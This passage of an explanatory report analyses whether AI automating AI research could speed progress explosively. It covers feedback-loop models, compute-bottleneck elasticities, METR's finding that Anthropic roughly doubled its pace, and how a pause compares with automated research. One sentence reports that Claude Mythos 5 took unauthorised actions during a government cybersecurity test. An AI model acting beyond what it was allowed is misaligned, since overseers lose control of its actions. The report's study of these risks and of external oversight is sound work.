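They counted total AI progress here and assumed that better software accounted for half of it in recent years. Matching three years of total progress through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. They concluded that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times faster than before and might be more than ten times faster. They did not expect it to be 30 times faster without a radically new approach to AI.

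Setting every parameter in the formula to its median helps to explain these odds. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, counting gains in capability as well as efficiency. An eightfold speed-up cuts this to 11 days. The feedback loop then shortens it only slightly, to about 10 days, before r drops below 1. By the end of the year, a doubling takes about a month. Software doubles about 26 times in that year, equivalent to a little over three years of AI progress. If the pace had stayed eight times faster all year, the year would have produced four years of progress.

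In the median case, nearly all the acceleration comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback loop. The 60% figure therefore depends mainly on how much a sudden abundance of AI labour would speed up research, which the interviews and the AutomatedCorp thought experiment were also meant to estimate. Feedback matters much more for the 20% figure. Davidson and Houlden say that fitting ten years of progress into one requires software's limits to be more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns to stay favourable until software gets close to them.

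Training time could also limit the feedback. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that, however fast the improvements grow, AI can improve without bound in a finite time only if developers keep shortening the time it takes to produce each generation. In a variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden required training time to halve whenever software progress became twice as fast, so developers used some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. This changed the probabilities by only one or two percentage points.

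### Many weak researchers or a few good ones

In the models described so far, enough copies of a weak AI system can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law, while if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks.

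Each condition has its own version of r, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI models has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency. He measures capability by how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that AI can complete, a length that has recently doubled about every four months. He calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After allowing for the part of this growth that comes from more compute, he gets an r of 3.45 for capability.

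Tadepalli then drew values at random from the plausible range for each input. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker condition in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are poor and the ranges are partly a matter of choice. Still, the result suggests that the main obstacle may be that AI workers do not become cheap fast enough, and not, as is commonly assumed, that some research tasks remain too hard for them.

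His model also assumes that a few tasks always need people, and it treats better-than-human judgement about what to research as just another gain in efficiency. It may therefore underestimate the effect of AI systems with unusually good research ideas. But it may overestimate progress in another respect, because it allocates all compute to running AI researchers and none to their experiments.

### How scarce compute could limit the speed-up

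Critics of the idea of a software intelligence explosion most often point to the compute that experiments need. In Davidson and Houlden's model, progress depends on labour and compute multiplied together, each raised to a power. More labour can then always make up for fixed compute, though with diminishing returns. Economists have a more general formula that does not guarantee this:

pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

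K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ determines how well one can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). This is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are good substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

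The limit is easy to calculate. When ρ is negative and labour grows without end, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ).

- σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4): (½)^(−2.5) = 5.7 times today's pace
- σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2): (½)^(−5) = 32 times today's pace

With the lower elasticity, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress less than sixfold. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow down again as it neared that limit. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how Epoch AI made this argument with an elasticity of 0.7, taken from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch thought complementarity that strong would end an explosion before software efficiency improved tenfold.

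The pace with a thousand times as much labour, roughly the increase in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, also varies greatly with the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so they could examine how far the companies had shifted from labour to compute in response.

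The answer depended on how they defined the compute input. When they used the raw amount of compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute very good substitutes. They then counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training run instead. Those runs had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, even though each unit of compute had become cheaper. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

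Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends on changes in staff numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, which casts doubt on the assumed ratio. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over the decade.

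The dispute therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments near full size, which Greenblatt and his critic left open. If they do, better algorithms will not help much. A method that makes experiments twice as efficient also makes the leading model twice as powerful for its compute, so a realistic test still uses the same share of the company's chips. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, every gain in efficiency lets them run more of them.

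### Davidson's replies

In April 2025, before Whitfill and Wu's paper came out, Davidson argued against using economy-wide elasticities. Economists usually measure what happens when the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas automated research could raise the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites guessed that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best. Companies also adapt over time. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers needs years to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI researchers might need only days or weeks to find ways to work with fewer experiments.

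He also had a good answer to the objection that full-sized experiments are a bottleneck. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run had fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it had not. Companies were hiring rapidly in the same years, so extra labour may have compensated for the missing experiments. That explanation would also count against the sceptics, who doubt that labour can substitute for experiments. However, some of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs rather than from research.

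Davidson concluded that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He thought compute would probably not block an explosion in its early stages but might well do so later. He gave a 10–40% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. His claim about the early stages is a little too strong, because with a thousand times the labour, an elasticity of 0.83 already gives less than a third of the speed-up that an elasticity of 1 does.

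A commenter found a deeper problem for both sides, which is that the formula with equal weights assumes labour and compute are in balance today. Like Greenblatt's slow-thinking aliens, a lone researcher with all of today's compute could put the same low elasticity into the formula and conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make progress only a few times faster. Existing AI companies already outpace such a person by much more than that. The ceiling depends on both the elasticity and how scarce labour is at the start, and nobody has measured either.

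### Algorithms that help only at large scale

Fixed compute could also limit what researchers discover. Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of the Transformer and some other algorithms grows with scale. An estimate of r made while training runs were growing may therefore count gains from extra compute as gains from research. Compute would hardly grow during a software intelligence explosion, so those gains would disappear.

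The effect could be very large. Tadepalli calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' results that efficiency improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold, or 9% a year, from changes that help equally at every scale. Dividing that rate by his figure for the growth of research staff gives an r of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. This estimate is too pessimistic, however, because AI companies already have enormous amounts of compute. A new method that works only at large scale would still give them all the benefit it offers at today's scale. They would miss only the further benefit of later training with even more compute.

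Davidson (2026) makes a similar point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, published in November. He accepts that such algorithms bias r upwards but argues that the size of the bias depends on how a company measures its progress. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold.

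A fair comparison would measure how well the 2026 algorithms would have done with the 2025 amount of compute. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the resulting model, the true gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson expects the bias to be small because he thinks companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, which leaves compute little time to grow.

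Even a small correction matters when r is so close to the threshold. In Davidson's example, the correction reduces the year's progress from 1.7 doublings to 1.3. The same proportional cut would lower Davidson and Houlden's median r from 1.2 to 0.9, turning acceleration into a slowdown. More frequent comparisons would shrink the correction, but Davidson is guessing at what companies do in private. The published estimates of r mostly compare models built over many years, during which compute grew enormously. Davidson has asked AI companies to publish the figures that would settle the matter.

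Larger computers have also let researchers find methods that nobody could have tested before. Davidson and Houlden accounted for this by cutting r from 3 to 1.7 for a fixed scale of hardware, based on the difference between two measurements of progress in image recognition. Automated researchers could miss such methods if they had to divide a fixed stock of chips among a huge number of small experiments. Davidson's example of a scale-dependent method is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tested which algorithms depend on scale, but left out a full mixture-of-experts model for lack of compute.

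### Which numbers matter most

Tadepalli found that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his model about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%. Efficiency growth is also the input whose estimates vary most, from 9% a year to more than threefold across his four sources. The threefold figure, from *The Price of Progress*, suits the model best because it tracks the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. However, it covers only a few models over about a year and a half.

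Cunningham and colleagues list what researchers know about each part of the feedback loop. They consider the effect of better algorithms on model capability the best-measured part, because many studies have examined how capability rises with compute. Researchers also have rough figures for company headcounts and the growth of computing capacity. But Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems to do research. This gap is serious because AI labour is a growing research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than headcount, dividing efficiency gains by headcount growth overestimates r.

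Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated from the available data how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. They measured capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They estimated that tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those seven points would have to make research about three times as productive, so each point would have to raise productivity by at least 15%. They estimated from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The loop is therefore still too weak to sustain itself, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

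## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

For years, estimates of how far AI could speed up AI research came mostly from guesses about hypothetical companies. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### METR's study of Anthropic

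Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked full-time on the estimate between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

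METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that the models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiplier were nearer 1.3 or 3.

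Including unreleased models makes a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that somebody who looked only at public models could see an unchanged pace apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, but the internal models rule out that reading. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, whose thought experiment predicted a twentyfold speed-up from full automation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

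In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping its competitors move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers might remain unsure even if they saw all of it.

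Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of a risk report that the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, though it found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a multiplier of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

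The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it might imminently meet the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the redacted version, thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

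### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can also progress faster because it has more chips, more staff or a good new method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Cotra assumes that Anthropic's human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate, which would sustain the old pace of progress but not double it.

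The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause for the faster improvement of Anthropic's models in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief comments begun in 2024. Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistants with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, and each company has had only one such speedup.

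Other evidence makes this explanation credible. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether a straight line or an accelerating curve better described progress on four measures of capability. It found acceleration on three of them, and reasoning models were responsible. A late start at Anthropic would also help explain why the multiplier falls to 1.4 when METR counts all developers, since the baseline would then already include OpenAI's faster period.

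METR's account is consistent with much of this, because METR also doubts that AI caused most of the initial acceleration in 2025. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. A one-off improvement in training methods should leave Anthropic's progress at a new, steady rate, whereas growing help from AI could make it faster and faster. But a steady rate would not prove nostalgebraist right, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and Anthropic might need ever more help from AI just to maintain its new pace. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so for now outsiders have to rely on its judgement.

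Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a separate problem about research compute, the compute used for experiments. If AI lets researchers write more experiments, every chip available for running them becomes more valuable, and the company has a strong incentive to add chips in proportion. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

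When labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

His argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do and does not show how much research compute it added. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes instead that labour growth has accelerated and compute growth has not. On that assumption, extra labour alone has already doubled the pace, so he infers that a severe compute bottleneck is unlikely. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic relieved the bottleneck by buying chips, and Davidson's inference is much weaker. Yearly figures for Anthropic's research compute would largely settle whether its growth accelerated.

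The word "share" can also mislead. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was an indirect cause of the whole gain. But only the part that comes from labour is relevant to predicting what happens with a fixed stock of chips, as in a software intelligence explosion.

### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity might only double progress

Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal self-assessments, put their gain from the company's internal models at about twelvefold. She argues that this fits well with a mere doubling of the pace of progress, because researchers' labour is only one input to software progress, which is itself only one input to AI progress.

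Cotra infers the speedup in software progress from the doubling. If the growth of training compute has not sped up, software must supply all the extra progress. On Epoch AI's central estimates, software has supplied about 59% of the growth in effective compute and training compute 41%. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, software progress must therefore be (2 − 0.41) ÷ 0.59 = 2.7 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

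Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, and a 2.7-fold speed-up requires about 7.3 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, she estimates that labour must rise four- to ninefold. She then raises the estimate to about tenfold, because faster progress has used up the easier discoveries sooner.

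The same assumptions can also be used to calculate overall progress from researchers' productivity. The table leaves out the growing difficulty of making discoveries and any added research compute.

| Gain in research labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 7.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.0 times |
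| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.5 times |

A small error in the measured pace of progress greatly changes the gain in researchers' labour that it implies. If Anthropic's progress is 2 times as fast, the implied gain is about sevenfold, but if it is 1.4 times as fast, the gain is less than threefold. The implied gain also depends on how well labour can replace experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.71 instead of 1, doubling overall progress would take a 14-fold gain in labour, and with 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough. Added compute reduces the gain in labour needed. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress becomes 2.7 times as fast if labour alone grows sixfold, or if labour and research compute each grow 2.7-fold. The agreement between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

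Cotra's tenfold gain means that each researcher could do ten days' work in one day, as if they thought, read and typed ten times faster. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

### Telling the causes apart

Cotra's formula treats every shortage of experiments the same way, but researchers might be delayed for several reasons, and each would show up differently in a company's records.

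If researchers lack chips, more experiments would sit coded but not yet run as AI wrote code faster, and a team that received more chips would quickly discover more. If the constraint is instead that individual training runs take weeks, extra chips for separate experiments would help little. Teams would gain more from shorter runs, or from better ways of predicting a long run's result from its early stages.

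The slowest work might also be whatever AI still does badly. Companies automate the easy tasks first, so people would spend a growing part of their day choosing research questions and judging results. Extra chips or more copies of the same model would do little to speed up that work, but a model with better judgement would help. A company could see this shift in records of how its staff spend their time.

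A fourth possibility is that the productivity gain is smaller than people believe. Timing similar tasks with and without AI would show whether it is. An AI company could test all four explanations at once by randomly giving some teams more chips, some a better model and some neither, then comparing how much each group improved its training methods.

No company has published such an experiment. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be important evidence against a severe shortage of experiments, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

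### Lines of code and self-reports

AI companies have published more figures about code than about discoveries. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This share does not measure how much faster the work gets done, because AI may write the easier half or code that people would not have bothered to write.

Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the code that its staff add to its programs. In July, METR (2026) estimated how much this might raise researchers' productivity. The calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, and that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If code and other work contribute equally to research, combining as labour and experiments do in Cotra's model, an eightfold rise in code makes a researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. The other formulas that METR tried also gave more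 than a doubling. The actual gain might be larger, since the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding.

The assumption about quality could easily be wrong. Amdahl's law gives another reason for caution. If every research result took a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, reducing coding time to zero would only double a researcher's output and the amount of code they produce. An eightfold rise means researchers now use far more code for each result. Some of this is probably useful, such as extra tests or a chart they would once have done without, and some may be padding. The gain of 2.8 assumes that the extra code is very useful.

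Surveys give similar or lower figures. METR (2026) reported in May that the median respondent to its survey thought AI tools had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. Value rises less than speed because people spend the time they save on less important tasks. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these numbers, including that its own staff gave lower answers.

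*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from spring 2026, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of the year, rising to 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its estimates were made before Mythos was announced. The twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff is several times higher than anything reported in the first half of the year. Better internal models may account for some of the difference, but the questions also differed, and the staff's answers were informal.

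METR has criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended larger samples, different framing and more finely graded answers. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that automated research posed very low risk if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

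### The randomised trial of 2025 and its successor

The best reason to distrust self-reports comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

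Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they had worked at only 0.84 times their speed without it, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, a twelvefold gain would really be eightfold. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to them.

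The slowdown itself is limited evidence about AI's effect in 2026, because the models were much weaker than today's and the programmers knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could help them less. METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but concluded in February 2026 that it could not trust the results. METR (2026) explained that many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who gained most from AI were presumably the least willing to give it up, so the results would understate how useful it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and its records of time spent were unreliable for some developers.

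The new data are weak evidence, but they pointed in the opposite direction from the first trial. METR's February progress report (2026) took them as a sign that more recent models do speed developers up. The difficulty of finding volunteers is also some evidence of a speedup, since few people would insist on keeping a tool they thought was slowing them down. But the first trial's participants also liked working with AI, and they were wrong about their speed. Researchers have thus largely lost their most reliable method of measuring individual productivity just as AI assistance has become widespread.

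### Tasks that are easy to check

METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, whose answers can be clearly checked. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the prospect of automated AI research seriously, but do not assume that it would lead to superintelligence.

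AI research includes some tasks whose results are easy to check and others whose results are not. An engineer who rewrites a training program to run faster can time it and know within minutes whether the change worked. It is much harder to check whether a line of research deserves half the company's chips for the next three months, and the company learns the answer only after it has used that computing time. If AI mainly gets better at the checkable work, researchers could become far more productive at engineering while people still have to choose the direction of the research.

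Nathan Lambert made an early version of this argument in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025). He agreed that AI could help with narrow, measurable goals, such as processing more text per second in training, but thought other things were holding back research. Good researchers examine the data, develop intuitions and occasionally take a risk on a large training run. He expected AI to make research easier and faster for a few years without an obvious acceleration.

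METR's findings count against that forecast, at least at Anthropic. But Lambert's criticism of benchmarks is still relevant. He observed that AI companies treat well-known benchmarks as targets and pay for new training data that closely resembles the questions. An index built from benchmarks can then rise faster than the models' usefulness in other work. This could have produced a false doubling only if Anthropic did more of it after October 2025 than before. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between Anthropic and its competitors, and one is that Anthropic does less of this than they do.

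Measurement is also becoming harder as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update on publicly available models, reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A test stops being informative once models solve nearly all of it, and harder tests take skilled people longer to write and to attempt.

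### Research with people still involved

All these measurements come from companies where people still direct the research. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that its model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Even if the projection is wrong, it implies that people were still in charge in late 2026. METR therefore measured a partial speed-up, and no company has yet supplied data on what happens when research no longer includes any human steps.

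The speedup from partial automation limits how much of the work people can still be doing. By Amdahl's law, if a researcher really gets a twelvefold gain, the work they still do themselves can take at most a twelfth of the time the whole project used to take. Automating that remainder could matter as much as everything automated so far, provided that AI could do it well and that experiments did not delay the project. If the real gain is only threefold, people may still supply up to a third of the original time, which would leave more work to automate.

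Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, because AI is already better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster, but he has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. A modest rise in capability has recently brought a large rise in useful research labour, which strengthens one part of the feedback loop, but a shortage of experiments could still limit progress at higher speeds than Anthropic has reached. Companies have also kept training larger models, so their record cannot show how much AI researchers would discover if the scale of training stopped growing.

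## The two speed-ups compared, and what each means for safety

Catch-up growth after a pause and automated AI research could both make AI progress many times faster than people are used to. Catch-up growth can at most return AI to its old trend, but automated research could take AI far beyond it.

### A worked comparison

The calculation below is an original illustration with round numbers and comes from none of the published models. Suppose that AI normally makes one year's worth of progress per year, that a pause stops progress for T years, and that developers then make up everything they lost in c years. In those c years they must make T years' worth of lost progress as well as the c years' worth that was due anyway:

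speed multiplier during catch-up = (T + c) ÷ c = 1 + T ÷ c

If developers make up for a five-year pause in one year, progress runs at 6 times its normal pace during that year. If they catch up in three months, progress runs at 21 times its normal pace. In both cases the pace then returns to normal, and AI is where it would have been without the pause.

Without a pause, a year of automated research at 20 times the normal pace, which is Greenblatt's best guess for AutomatedCorp, would bring 20 years' worth of progress. The table also includes a case in which developers recover only half of what they lost, and one in which automation doubles the pace, as METR found at Anthropic.

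| Scenario | Speed multiplier | Duration | Position afterwards, compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year pause, full catch-up in a year | 6 | 1 year | level |
| Five-year pause, full catch-up in three months | 21 | 3 months | level |
| Five-year pause, half recovered in a year | 3.5 | 1 year | 2.5 years behind |
| Five-year pause, half recovered in three months | 11 | 3 months | 2.5 years behind |
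| No pause, automated research at 20 times | 20 | 1 year | 19 years ahead |
| No pause, automated research at 2 times | 2 | 1 year | 1 year ahead |

Greenblatt's 20-fold speed-up applies only to algorithms. If software supplies 59% of progress and the growth of training compute supplies the rest at its usual rate, the overall multiplier is 0.59 × 20 + 0.41 = 12.2, and AI ends the year about 11 years ahead of trend. Even three years' worth of progress in one year, which he thought hard to avoid, would leave AI two years ahead of trend, whereas catch-up growth cannot put AI ahead of trend.

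Which speed-up is more abrupt depends heavily on the multiplier for automated research. If it is 2, the burst after a pause is faster than automated research whenever developers make up the pause in less time than it lasted. If it is 20, they would have to make up a five-year pause in about three months to match the speed of automated research.

Assuming a five-year pause with full recovery is also generous. A three-year halt to all capabilities research might let the stock of chips grow fivefold, which is worth about five months of progress at the present rate. If developers take a year to put those chips to use, progress runs at 1.4 times its normal pace during that year. If they take only three months, it runs at 2.6 times the normal pace. A three-year cap on training compute might let the stock grow 16-fold, worth eight or nine months of progress, which raises the multipliers to 1.7 and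 3.8. The rebound from a realistic pause would therefore be comparable to the acceleration Anthropic has already gone through, but shorter.

The only real pauses so far have been much shorter. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. If OpenAI made up its lost two weeks over the next ten, it progressed at 1.2 times its normal pace during those ten weeks.

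The calculation assumes that the normal pace would have stayed constant without a pause. But AI might have begun to automate research during those years, and no stockpile of chips could then bring developers to where they would have been without the pause. They would first have to reach automated research, and a pause changes both when they get there and how quickly they approach it.

Suppose AI is two years of normal progress away from automating research. Without a pause, it gets there in two years. If a five-year pause is followed by a rebound at six times the normal pace, it gets there four months after the pause ends. The pause delays automated research by three years and four months, but people have four months instead of two years to study the systems that lead up to it. If the rebound after a three-year halt recovers only five months of progress, AI still takes 19 months to get there.

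### How stored hardware could amplify automated research

The two speed-ups can also multiply each other. A company that automates research after a pause has more chips than it would have had at the same level of AI ability without the pause, so it can run more AI researchers and more experiments.

Suppose that the output of AI labour rises with the number of copies to the power 0.4. This assumed exponent lies between the values Greenblatt used to account for duplicated work, 0.3 for large companies and 0.7 for small ones. Ten times as many copies then produce 10^0.4 = 2.5 times the output. If the company also has ten times as much compute for experiments, Greenblatt's formula for software progress, labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, gives a larger gain.

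| Growth in the stock of chips | Output of AI labour | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 times | 1.9 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 4.7 times |
| 16 times | 3.0 times | 6.4 times |

With the chips from a three-year halt, research that would have run at 20 times the normal pace would run at nearly 60 times. That estimate is probably too high. If nobody has improved the algorithms during the halt, developers will need a larger model to reach the same ability, and each copy will need more compute to run. A model trained with five times as much compute typically has a little over twice as many parameters, so five times the chips would run only about 2.2 times as many copies. The gain in the pace of software progress then falls from 2.9 times to about 2.5 times.

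A company could get a similar boost without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI automated its research and then bought or rented enough chips to control half of the world's supply, its compute would grow three- to fivefold, as much as the world's might grow during a three-year halt. It would have to outbid other users, but a company with automated researchers could probably raise the money.

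### Riché's model of a pause that backfires

Maxime Riché modelled this interaction in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) and concluded that a pause in software research could make takeoff faster and more dangerous.

In Riché's model, AI capability is the sum of three logarithms: money invested in training, computation per dollar, and capability per unit of computation. Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level, such as the point where AI can do more than 90% of cognitive work. Each factor has a limited pool of possible gains, and Riché calls what remains an overhang. Since the takeoff level is fixed, developers who have gained less from one factor must have gained more from the others. If they stop improving software and keep buying chips, they reach takeoff with many software improvements still to be found.

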